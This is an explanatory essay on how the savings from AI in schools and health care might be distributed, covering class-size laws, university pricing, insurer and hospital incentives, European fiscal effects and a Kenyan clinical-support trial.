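American public schools could not replace teachers with aides and software, because states generally require licensed teachers and many limit class sizes. Under such rules, better software cannot lower the number of teachers a school needs. Florida's constitution caps core classes at 18 pupils in the early grades and 25 in high school. A 2022 New York State law phases in caps of 20 to 25 in New York City, and the city's Independent Budget Office estimated that complying would take about 17,700 more teachers.

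Schools sometimes find a way around class-size caps. In 2010, Miami's school district wanted to meet Florida's class-size law without hiring more teachers. It put more than 7,000 pupils in computer labs, where they took online courses with an assistant in the room instead of a teacher. The caps did not apply to online courses, so a lab could hold 35 or 40 pupils. This suggests that other districts under financial pressure would do the same with AI.

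Every state also requires children to attend school or receive an equivalent education, usually for a set number of days or hours. A child who learned a year's math in three months would still need somewhere to go for the other six months of the school year. Every state allows parents to teach their children at home, and an AI tutor could save them a lot of work, but one parent usually has to stay home.

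In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced restrictions on generative AI, Education Week reported. New York City's ban covers pupils in elementary and middle school, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. Unless officials make exceptions, such bans also cover AI tutors designed for schools. They cannot stop children from using chatbots at home, where nobody checks whether a pupil is asking for an explanation or an answer. The bans may not last. New York City blocked ChatGPT on its schools' networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision four months later.

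States also decide which new public schools may open. In December 2024, Arizona approved Unbound Academy, an online charter school that uses Alpha's method. Pennsylvania rejected it the next month, partly because the method was untested.

For colleges, the main obstacle is accreditation, an independent body's approval of a college's quality. Students can use federal grants and loans only at accredited colleges. Online courses without "regular and substantive interaction" with qualified instructors count as correspondence courses, and a college that offers mostly correspondence courses loses access to federal aid. In 2017, the Education Department's inspector general said that Western Governors University had too little of this interaction and should repay $713 million. The department decided in 2019 not to collect the money, but a college that taught entirely with AI would face the same risk.

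### Do universities spend whatever they raise?

Even if regulators allowed it, a university that saved money with AI might not lower its price. In 1980, Howard Bowen, an economist who had led three American colleges and universities, argued that a university's revenue determines its costs. He wrote that universities want excellence, prestige and influence, and that there is no limit to what they could usefully spend on these, so each one raises all the money it can and spends all it raises. If Bowen was right and AI saves a university $1,000 per student, it will spend the $1,000 on laboratories, scholarships or star professors instead of lowering its price.

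The theory is hard to test because a nonprofit's spending always roughly matches its revenue, whichever causes the other. Robert Martin and Carter Hill estimated in 2014 that Bowen's effect explained more of the rise in costs at research universities between 1987 and 2005 than the cost disease did, accounting for 51 percent of the rise at public universities and 43 percent at private ones. Robert Archibald and David Feldman reached the opposite conclusion in 2008. They pointed out that college costs had risen much like the prices of dentistry and other services that employ highly educated people but whose providers do not compete for prestige.

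Helland and Tabarrok found that the share of spending on administration held steady. This is evidence against waste as the cause of rising tuition, but it is consistent with Bowen's theory, because a university could raise more money every year and still divide it in the same proportions.

Changes in student aid are a better test, because they change how much money universities can raise without changing what teaching costs. David Lucca and colleagues found that when the government raised limits on subsidized student loans, tuition rose by about 60 cents for each extra dollar. Stephanie Cellini and Claudia Goldin found that for-profit colleges whose students could get federal aid charged about 78 percent more than similar colleges whose students could not. Both results suggest that colleges charge what students can pay. But David Deming and Christopher Walters found that when public colleges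 received more money, more students enrolled and graduated, so the extra spending helped students.

In July 2026, the government capped federal loans for new graduate students, who could previously borrow the full cost of their programs. Santa Clara University's law school had already announced a $16,000 scholarship for every new full-time student, which brought its price close to the cap. If other schools do the same, the cap will have lowered prices more than any teaching technology has so far.

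Bowen's theory probably describes selective universities well, because applicants compete for their places and the universities would gain little by lowering prices. It is a poor fit for Western Governors and Georgia Tech's online program, which compete for working adults who compare prices. Savings from AI are more likely to reach students there.

### Where education differs from medicine

AI tutors face fewer legal obstacles than AI doctors because tutoring, unlike medicine, requires no license and American courts have mostly refused to hear claims that a school taught badly. In 1976, a California appeals court rejected the case of a young man who had graduated from high school barely able to read, partly because it saw no clear standard for good teaching. A company whose AI tutor teaches badly therefore has little reason to fear a malpractice suit.

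States and districts also fund public schools largely by the number of pupils, which resembles capitation and differs from how most American doctors are paid. A school therefore gets no extra money for giving more lessons or describing its pupils as harder to teach, apart from funding for disabilities and other special needs. A school that saves money can keep it, and administrators usually spend it on more staff or better pay. Cheaper teaching is also less likely to cause a surge in quantity like the one in gallbladder surgery, because nearly every child already attends school and falling birth rates are shrinking enrollment. Spending would rise mainly through more adults per pupil, as it has since 1950.

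The largest difference between teaching and medicine is that students have to do the work themselves to benefit. A patient can benefit from an operation while asleep, and a correct prescription works just as well whether or not the patient understands it. A student who has AI write an essay doesn't learn what writing it would have taught. As AI writes better essays, schools will have to spend more of their teachers' time on supervised work and exams to find out what students can do alone.

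## Who would receive the savings

Suppose an American hospital uses AI to save $1 on the care of a patient who has insurance through work. That dollar must pass through several contracts before it can reach the patient's family, and someone can keep part of it at each one. For example, the AI company might charge 20 cents, and the hospital and the insurer might split the other 80 cents equally at their next negotiation. If the insurer keeps a fifth of its half and passes the rest to the employer, the employer eventually turns that money into higher pay, on which workers owe about 30 percent in tax.

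| Recipient | Cents | What decides the share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI company | 20 | How many rivals sell similar software |
| Hospital and its staff | 40 | Whether the insurer can send patients elsewhere |
| Insurer | 8 | Whether employers can easily switch insurers |
| Workers and their families | 22 | Whether employers compete for workers |
| Government | 10 | Tax rates on wages |

The government gets a share because the United States taxes wages but not the premiums employers pay. The employer may keep the whole 32 cents until it next sets pay, but it gets nothing in the long run. With a Medicare patient, the hospital at first keeps whatever the AI company doesn't take. Once Medicare lowers its fee, most of the saving goes to taxpayers. A patient who pays cash at a clinic with many competitors could receive most of the dollar.

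Much of the money saved was previously someone's pay. If a hospital saves by employing fewer billing clerks, everyone else's gain comes from the wages those clerks lose.

### Companies, clinicians and workers

Pearson (2026) argues in *AI Has the Potential to Lower Healthcare Spending. Will it?* that health care organizations tend to absorb savings instead of passing them on. She gives the example of a hospital system that pays an AI company $12 million for a tool that saves $10 million in labor costs. The hospital system would then want to recover the $2 million difference from patients and insurers.

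The savings companies expect from AI so far are large for them but small per patient. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital company HCA Healthcare expects about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. Spread over the roughly 50 million people with UnitedHealth medical coverage, $1 billion is $20 each. The Miami Herald reports that Wall Street expects UnitedHealth's AI spending, $3 billion over two years, to raise its earnings, so investors don't expect patients to get all of the savings. The federal rule on how insurers spend premiums limits administration and profit together, so an insurer that spends less on administration can keep the difference as profit.

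Sometimes the company and the patient both gain. An executive at the insurer Cigna told Fortune (2026) that a targeted AI campaign led more than 80 percent of patients to choose a biosimilar, a cheaper near-copy of a biological drug. She said the campaign gave Cigna "a lot more margin" and saved patients a couple of hundred million dollars.

Employers could demand more of the savings. They cover over 165 million people and spend nearly $1 trillion a year on health care, but most can't tell whether the prices they pay are competitive, according to PHTI. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a pro-market think tank, suggests that employers use AI to search published hospital prices and share the savings with workers who choose cheaper care. AEI notes that insurers won't necessarily do this for employers, since insurers can profit as easily when costs are high.

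Clinicians may gain money or time. In one study that Axios cites, doctors who adopted an AI scribe did additional billable work worth $3,044 a year. More than three-quarters of American doctors work for hospitals or other companies, so the employer usually collects that money first. A doctor who saves an hour could see more patients, spend longer with each one or go home earlier. Doctors at a November conference disagreed on whether patients would get any of the time (Health Data Management, *Doctors disagree on whether AI’s time savings will reach patients*, 2026). In the long run, clinicians' pay depends on whether AI makes their remaining skills scarcer, as seems to have happened to radiologists, or lets lower-paid staff do the work.

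The best evidence on workers comes from price increases. *Who Pays for Rising Health Care Prices?* (Brot, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied hospital mergers, some of which raised prices much more than others. It used tax records to compare employers by how heavily their workers relied on the hospitals with the largest increases. Higher hospital prices passed almost fully into insurance premiums, and employers outside health care responded by cutting jobs. For every extra dollar hospitals collected, payroll at those employers fell by $1.69, though the true figure could be anywhere from $0.49 to $2.88. Payroll fell by more than premiums rose because each lost job removed a whole wage.

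If the effects of rising hospital prices also work in reverse, lower prices would create jobs as well as raise pay, and workers could gain more than a dollar for each dollar that prices fall. But the study covers only price increases, and an employer that has learned to manage with fewer people may not rehire when premiums fall.

### Why expensive services matter most to people with low incomes

An employer pays about the same health insurance premium for a receptionist as for a surgeon. In 2025, average family coverage cost about $27,000, which is 60 percent of the pay of someone who earns $45,000 and 10 percent of the pay of someone who earns $270,000. If AI cut that premium by a tenth and employers passed all the savings on to workers, the lower-paid worker would in effect get a 6 percent raise and the higher-paid one a 1 percent raise. Consistent with this, Brot and colleagues found that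 the job losses fell on people who had earned between $20,000 and $100,000, with no measurable effect on people who had earned more.

They found no effect below it either, because the lowest-paid workers rarely get insurance from an employer. Only about 10 percent of people in the bottom quarter by income have it, compared with 84 percent of those just below the top 1 percent. Many people with low incomes rely on Medicaid or subsidized insurance instead, so they lose coverage when governments decide it costs too much. CMS projected that 4.7 million fewer people would buy their own insurance in 2026 because temporary subsidies had ended.

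Insurance doesn't remove the problem, because employers have raised deductibles to hold premiums down. *I Interviewed A Doctor About A.I. In Health Care* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites a study that found that more than a quarter of Americans have medical debt and one in six owes more than $5,000.

Cheaper goods make up for only part of this. Suppose a family spends $3,000 a year on clothes, furniture and electronics and $6,000 on medical care and child care. If the price of the goods falls by half, the family saves $1,500, but a 25 percent increase in the price of the services cancels the gain. Even free goods would save the family only $3,000, which a 50 percent increase would cancel, and the price of a nurse's time can keep rising as long as other wages do.

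A family can't replace child care with a second television, and a parent who can't afford child care may have to give up a job. The average worker's pay should keep up with the price of services, as in Baumol's model, but a bus driver's pay has not kept up with a nurse's. Free AI services compensate poor families better than cheap goods do, because they provide help these families could rarely buy, such as evening tutoring or an explanation of a hospital bill.

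### AI for the poor and people for the rich

Rich people already pay for more human attention. Concierge doctors charge a membership fee, often $2,000 a year or more, for quick appointments and long visits, and parents at Alpha School pay for one adult for every few children. If AI becomes good enough for ordinary care, programs for people with low incomes could save money by offering little besides AI. In *AI and healthcare*, Sandle (2026) considers whether this would be "economy class" medicine or a way to give more people access to expertise. Doctors who treat poor patients argue in The Nation (2026) that the gains from medical AI are going to those who already have power in the health system.

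Software can also lead to worse care for poor patients without anyone intending it. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help. It used the predicted cost of patients' care to estimate how sick they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those chosen from about 18 to 47 percent. Uché Blackstock, an emergency physician, argues in KFF's *AI in Health Care* (2026) that the communities these tools are meant to serve should help govern them, along with regulators and review boards.

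The reply to the two-tier objection is that many people now get no care or bad care, so AI could help them without matching a good doctor. About 17 percent of American adults have no primary care physician. Bebinger (2026) describes Tammy MacDonald of Westwood, Massachusetts, whose doctor died suddenly. She needed refills for her blood pressure drugs and a follow-up after a breast cancer scare. She called ten practices near Boston, and none was taking new patients, though a few offered her an appointment in a year and a half or two years. An AI that could safely renew her prescriptions would have been far better than that wait, though it could not have examined her breast.

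This is a strong argument for letting people like MacDonald use AI now, but a weaker one for AI-only care in the long run. An AI service makes a shortage of doctors easier to tolerate, so a state has less reason to train more of them or to pay them enough to accept Medicaid patients. People also get much less out of a chatbot than it can provide, as the Oxford trial found, and those with little schooling or poor English may get the least. An AI service for poor patients therefore needs a quick way to reach a clinician, which will be its most expensive part.

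The opposite could also happen, with the rich getting the best AI. City AM's *AI will transform healthcare, but it won’t necessarily make it fairer* warns that systems being built today will determine who receives early treatment and enhancement and who is left with baseline care. The strongest models cost more to run, and they can do more for a patient who also buys frequent blood tests, scans and a wearable monitor. If AI diagnoses illness better than doctors, a poor patient with only a hurried doctor would be worse off than a rich one with a good model.

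The gap between rich and poor in access to software may not last long, because the price of a given level of AI has been falling so fast that last year's best model soon costs very little. The gap in access to everything else could last much longer. When a model finds a suspicious lump, a rich patient can have it removed that week, while a poorer one may have to wait. So the most likely division is between people who have only AI and people who also have doctors, nurses and tests.

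### When taxes pay for the service

In most of Europe, governments buy health care and schooling with tax money, so savings should go to taxpayers. But Bastani and colleagues find that AI could leave European governments with larger deficits, even as the economy grows.

Their model has two channels. The first is the tax base. The European Union's members tax income from labor at 37.0 percent on average and income from capital at 19.6 percent, so when machines take over tasks and income shifts from wages to capital, governments collect less from each euro. The second is spending, because public services can take up a larger or smaller share of the economy. Together they give the change in the deficit:

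change in deficit = 1.196 × (change in public services' share) − 0.174 × (change in labor's share)

All changes are in percentage points of value added, which is roughly GDP. The 0.174 is the gap between the two tax rates. The first multiplier is above one because governments tax private consumption but not public services, so they lose revenue when spending shifts toward public services.

Bastani and colleagues calibrated the model to the EU's 27 members in 2023. Public administration, defense, education, health and social work made up 18.3 percent of value added. Wages accounted for 77.6 percent of value added in those services and 46.1 percent in the rest of the economy. In the main scenario, where machines take over another 5 percent of private tasks and 2.5 percent of tasks in public services, labor's share of income falls by about 4.5 points. Multiplying that fall by 0.174 gives a 0.79-point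 increase in the deficit.

The result depends on how much of these services the government provides. It could provide as much as people would choose if they paid the full cost themselves, or it could freeze the number of school places, hospital treatments and hours of care at today's level.

| | Services follow demand | Services frozen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of output | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Growth of public services | 11.3% | 0% |
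| Effect of spending on the deficit (points) | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Effect of the tax base on the deficit (points) | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Total change in the deficit (points) | +0.87 | −1.54 |

If services follow demand, the economy grows by 12 percent, but the deficit still rises by nearly one percentage point of value added. That is about two-thirds of the increase in spending that the European Commission expects from aging between 2022 and 2070. The cost disease causes a tenth of the rise in the deficit. Nearly all the rest comes from the tax system, since income from capital grows by 23 percent and wages by 2.8 percent. Part of that capital income pays for the extra machines and for replacing worn-out ones, so it isn't all profit.

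Freezing public services would shrink the deficit instead of enlarging it, but private consumption would rise by 17 percent while patients and pupils got nothing more. Voters might not accept that for long. Between the two cases, public services could grow by 7.3 percent without changing the deficit. Europeans could therefore have noticeably more care and teaching than today at existing tax rates, but less than they would want.

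Automating public services faster makes the deficit grow slightly more if services follow demand. The deficit rises by 0.92 points when machines take over 5 percent more tasks in public services, compared with 0.83 points when they take over no more. The services become cheaper, but people want more of them as the economy grows, and even more income shifts to lightly taxed capital.

The effect varies by country, from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia, mostly because the gap between labor and capital taxes differs. It also depends on who owns the capital that automation adds and where it is taxed. If foreign investors own all of it and pay tax only in their home countries, the deficit rises by 2.9 points, even when services are frozen. That matters for Europe because most of the leading AI companies are American. If governments tax the capital where firms use it, the deficit rises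 by 0.8 points when services follow demand and 0.2 when they are frozen.

These are scenarios, not forecasts, and they depend heavily on some of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that everyone keeps a job, so it leaves out unemployment benefits and the taxes that unemployed people would stop paying. It also assumes that demand for services grows in proportion to income, though demand for medicine may grow faster than that. Both assumptions may make the deficit look too small. But the main results also assume that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If governments tied them to prices or wages instead, benefits would shrink by 1.5 to 2 points relative to the economy, which would more than offset the larger deficit.

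The main model also covers only AI that replaces workers. In an extension where AI makes teachers and doctors more productive at the tasks they keep, services become cheaper and the deficit falls.

### Countries with few doctors

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. If AI doubled what each African doctor could do, the region would still have the equivalent of less than a sixth as many doctors per person as the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often with nobody senior to ask.

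Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI that checks clinical officers' work. The program, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem. The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Devex reports that officers with the AI made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Penda published the study jointly with OpenAI, whose model the program uses.

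A randomized trial then tested whether patients did better with AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues randomly gave it to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient had died or still had symptoms. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. A coauthor said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that failure was so rare that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

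Kenyan family physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the visits did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. But they judged written notes, and the program prompts officers to fill gaps in those notes, so some of the improvement may reflect more complete notes. The experts rated 92 percent of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only a fifth of them and disregarded nearly a quarter.

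The AI cost 4 cents per patient, and antibiotic use was about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, so the AI may have paid for itself, not counting computers and training. These were well-run city clinics using a model from 2025. A newer model could do more good in a rural clinic with weaker staff, if the clinic had electricity and kept electronic records.

AI may help more by saving scarce doctors' time. In a trial published in 2026 with about 2,000 patients at two Chinese medical centers, Tao and colleagues had a chatbot take each patient's history and write a referral report before the patient saw a specialist. Consultations took 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. A specialist could see about 40 percent more patients at that pace, a gain close to that from automated eye screening in Bangladesh.

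But advice is only the start of treatment. One of Penda's officers, Vyonne Njeri, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because it was beating too fast, and she heard a murmur. The boy then needed a specialist to confirm a heart defect, drugs to treat it and possibly surgery. In a place with none of these, the alert would have done little more than let his parents know what was wrong.

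In the trial, care often stopped before treatment. Officers with the AI classified 1,447 patients as at risk of diabetes, but only 74 of them had a test. Of the 132 people they newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 23 started treatment. Without the AI, 5.8 percent had the test, compared with 5.1 percent with it, and 24 percent started treatment, compared with 17 percent, though these differences could be due to chance. Some of these patients may have needed a second reading first, and others may not have been able to pay. Antibiotics alone cost $3.71 per patient in the AI group, more than 90 times as much as the AI. The Nigerian tutoring program was also limited by the need to pay for classrooms, computers and teachers.

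In poor countries, AI can help treat more patients with existing staff and drugs, and patients who pay cash could benefit directly. Governments and donors would have to spend more on drugs, laboratories and nurses to get the full value of better diagnoses, but foreign aid is shrinking.

### What governments can do

In July 2026, Elon Musk predicted that AI and robots would make goods and services so plentiful by 2036 that money would not matter. Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reads this as a warning that producing abundance and distributing it are separate problems. Khosla had already warned in his 2024 essay that AI could enrich a small elite while everyone else faces economic instability. This warning deserves more weight than his forecast of abundance,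 because his investments give him a reason to exaggerate the abundance but not the danger of inequality.

Public payers can claim part of the savings by cutting their prices. Medicare spent $1.1 trillion in 2024, so cutting its prices by 3 percent would save about $34 billion a year. Pearson argues that private insurers should also negotiate lower rates when AI cuts the cost of care. But if fees fall below costs, clinics will stop accepting the patients the cut was meant to help, which is a reason to lower prices gradually and separately for each service.

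A government could also provide the AI. At Penda's 4 cents per patient, an AI check of every visit to an American doctor's office would cost about $40 million a year in computing, though supervision and liability would cost far more. A free public service would limit what private companies could charge for the same thing. California has tried something similar with insulin, which it began selling under its own label in January 2026 for $11 a pen. But public provision works best for simple, standard products, and a public AI doctor would need constant updating. Officials would also have to decide how readily it recommends expensive tests.

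Licensing reform most helps people who have no doctor, because it lets companies sell them care directly at a low price. It doesn't help people who need an operation and can't pay for it. The reform costs the government little, but it takes income from clinicians, who will probably oppose it.

Taxes and transfers can help people who don't benefit from cheaper services. Khosla wants to tax capital gains like wages and use the money to exempt everyone earning under $100,000 from federal income tax. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed shifting taxes from labor toward capital and creating a public wealth fund that pays returns to citizens. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (quoted in Lichtenberg, *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, 2026). But Bastani and colleagues' results broadly support shifting taxes toward capital,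 because the gap between labor and capital taxes causes most of the deficit in their model.

Khosla's exemption would do little for the poor. A single person earning $90,000 would save about $11,000 a year, and one earning $25,000 would save about $900. A parent who already owes no income tax would get nothing. A wealth fund that paid everyone the same amount would help that parent much more.

Cash payments that rise only with general inflation will buy less medical care over time if medicine keeps getting relatively more expensive. Suppose a government pays a family $10,000 a year, adjusted for general inflation, and medical prices rise 2 percentage points a year faster than that. After 20 years, the payment buys about a third less medical care. To prevent this, the government would have to raise the payment as fast as medical prices or insure the family's care directly.
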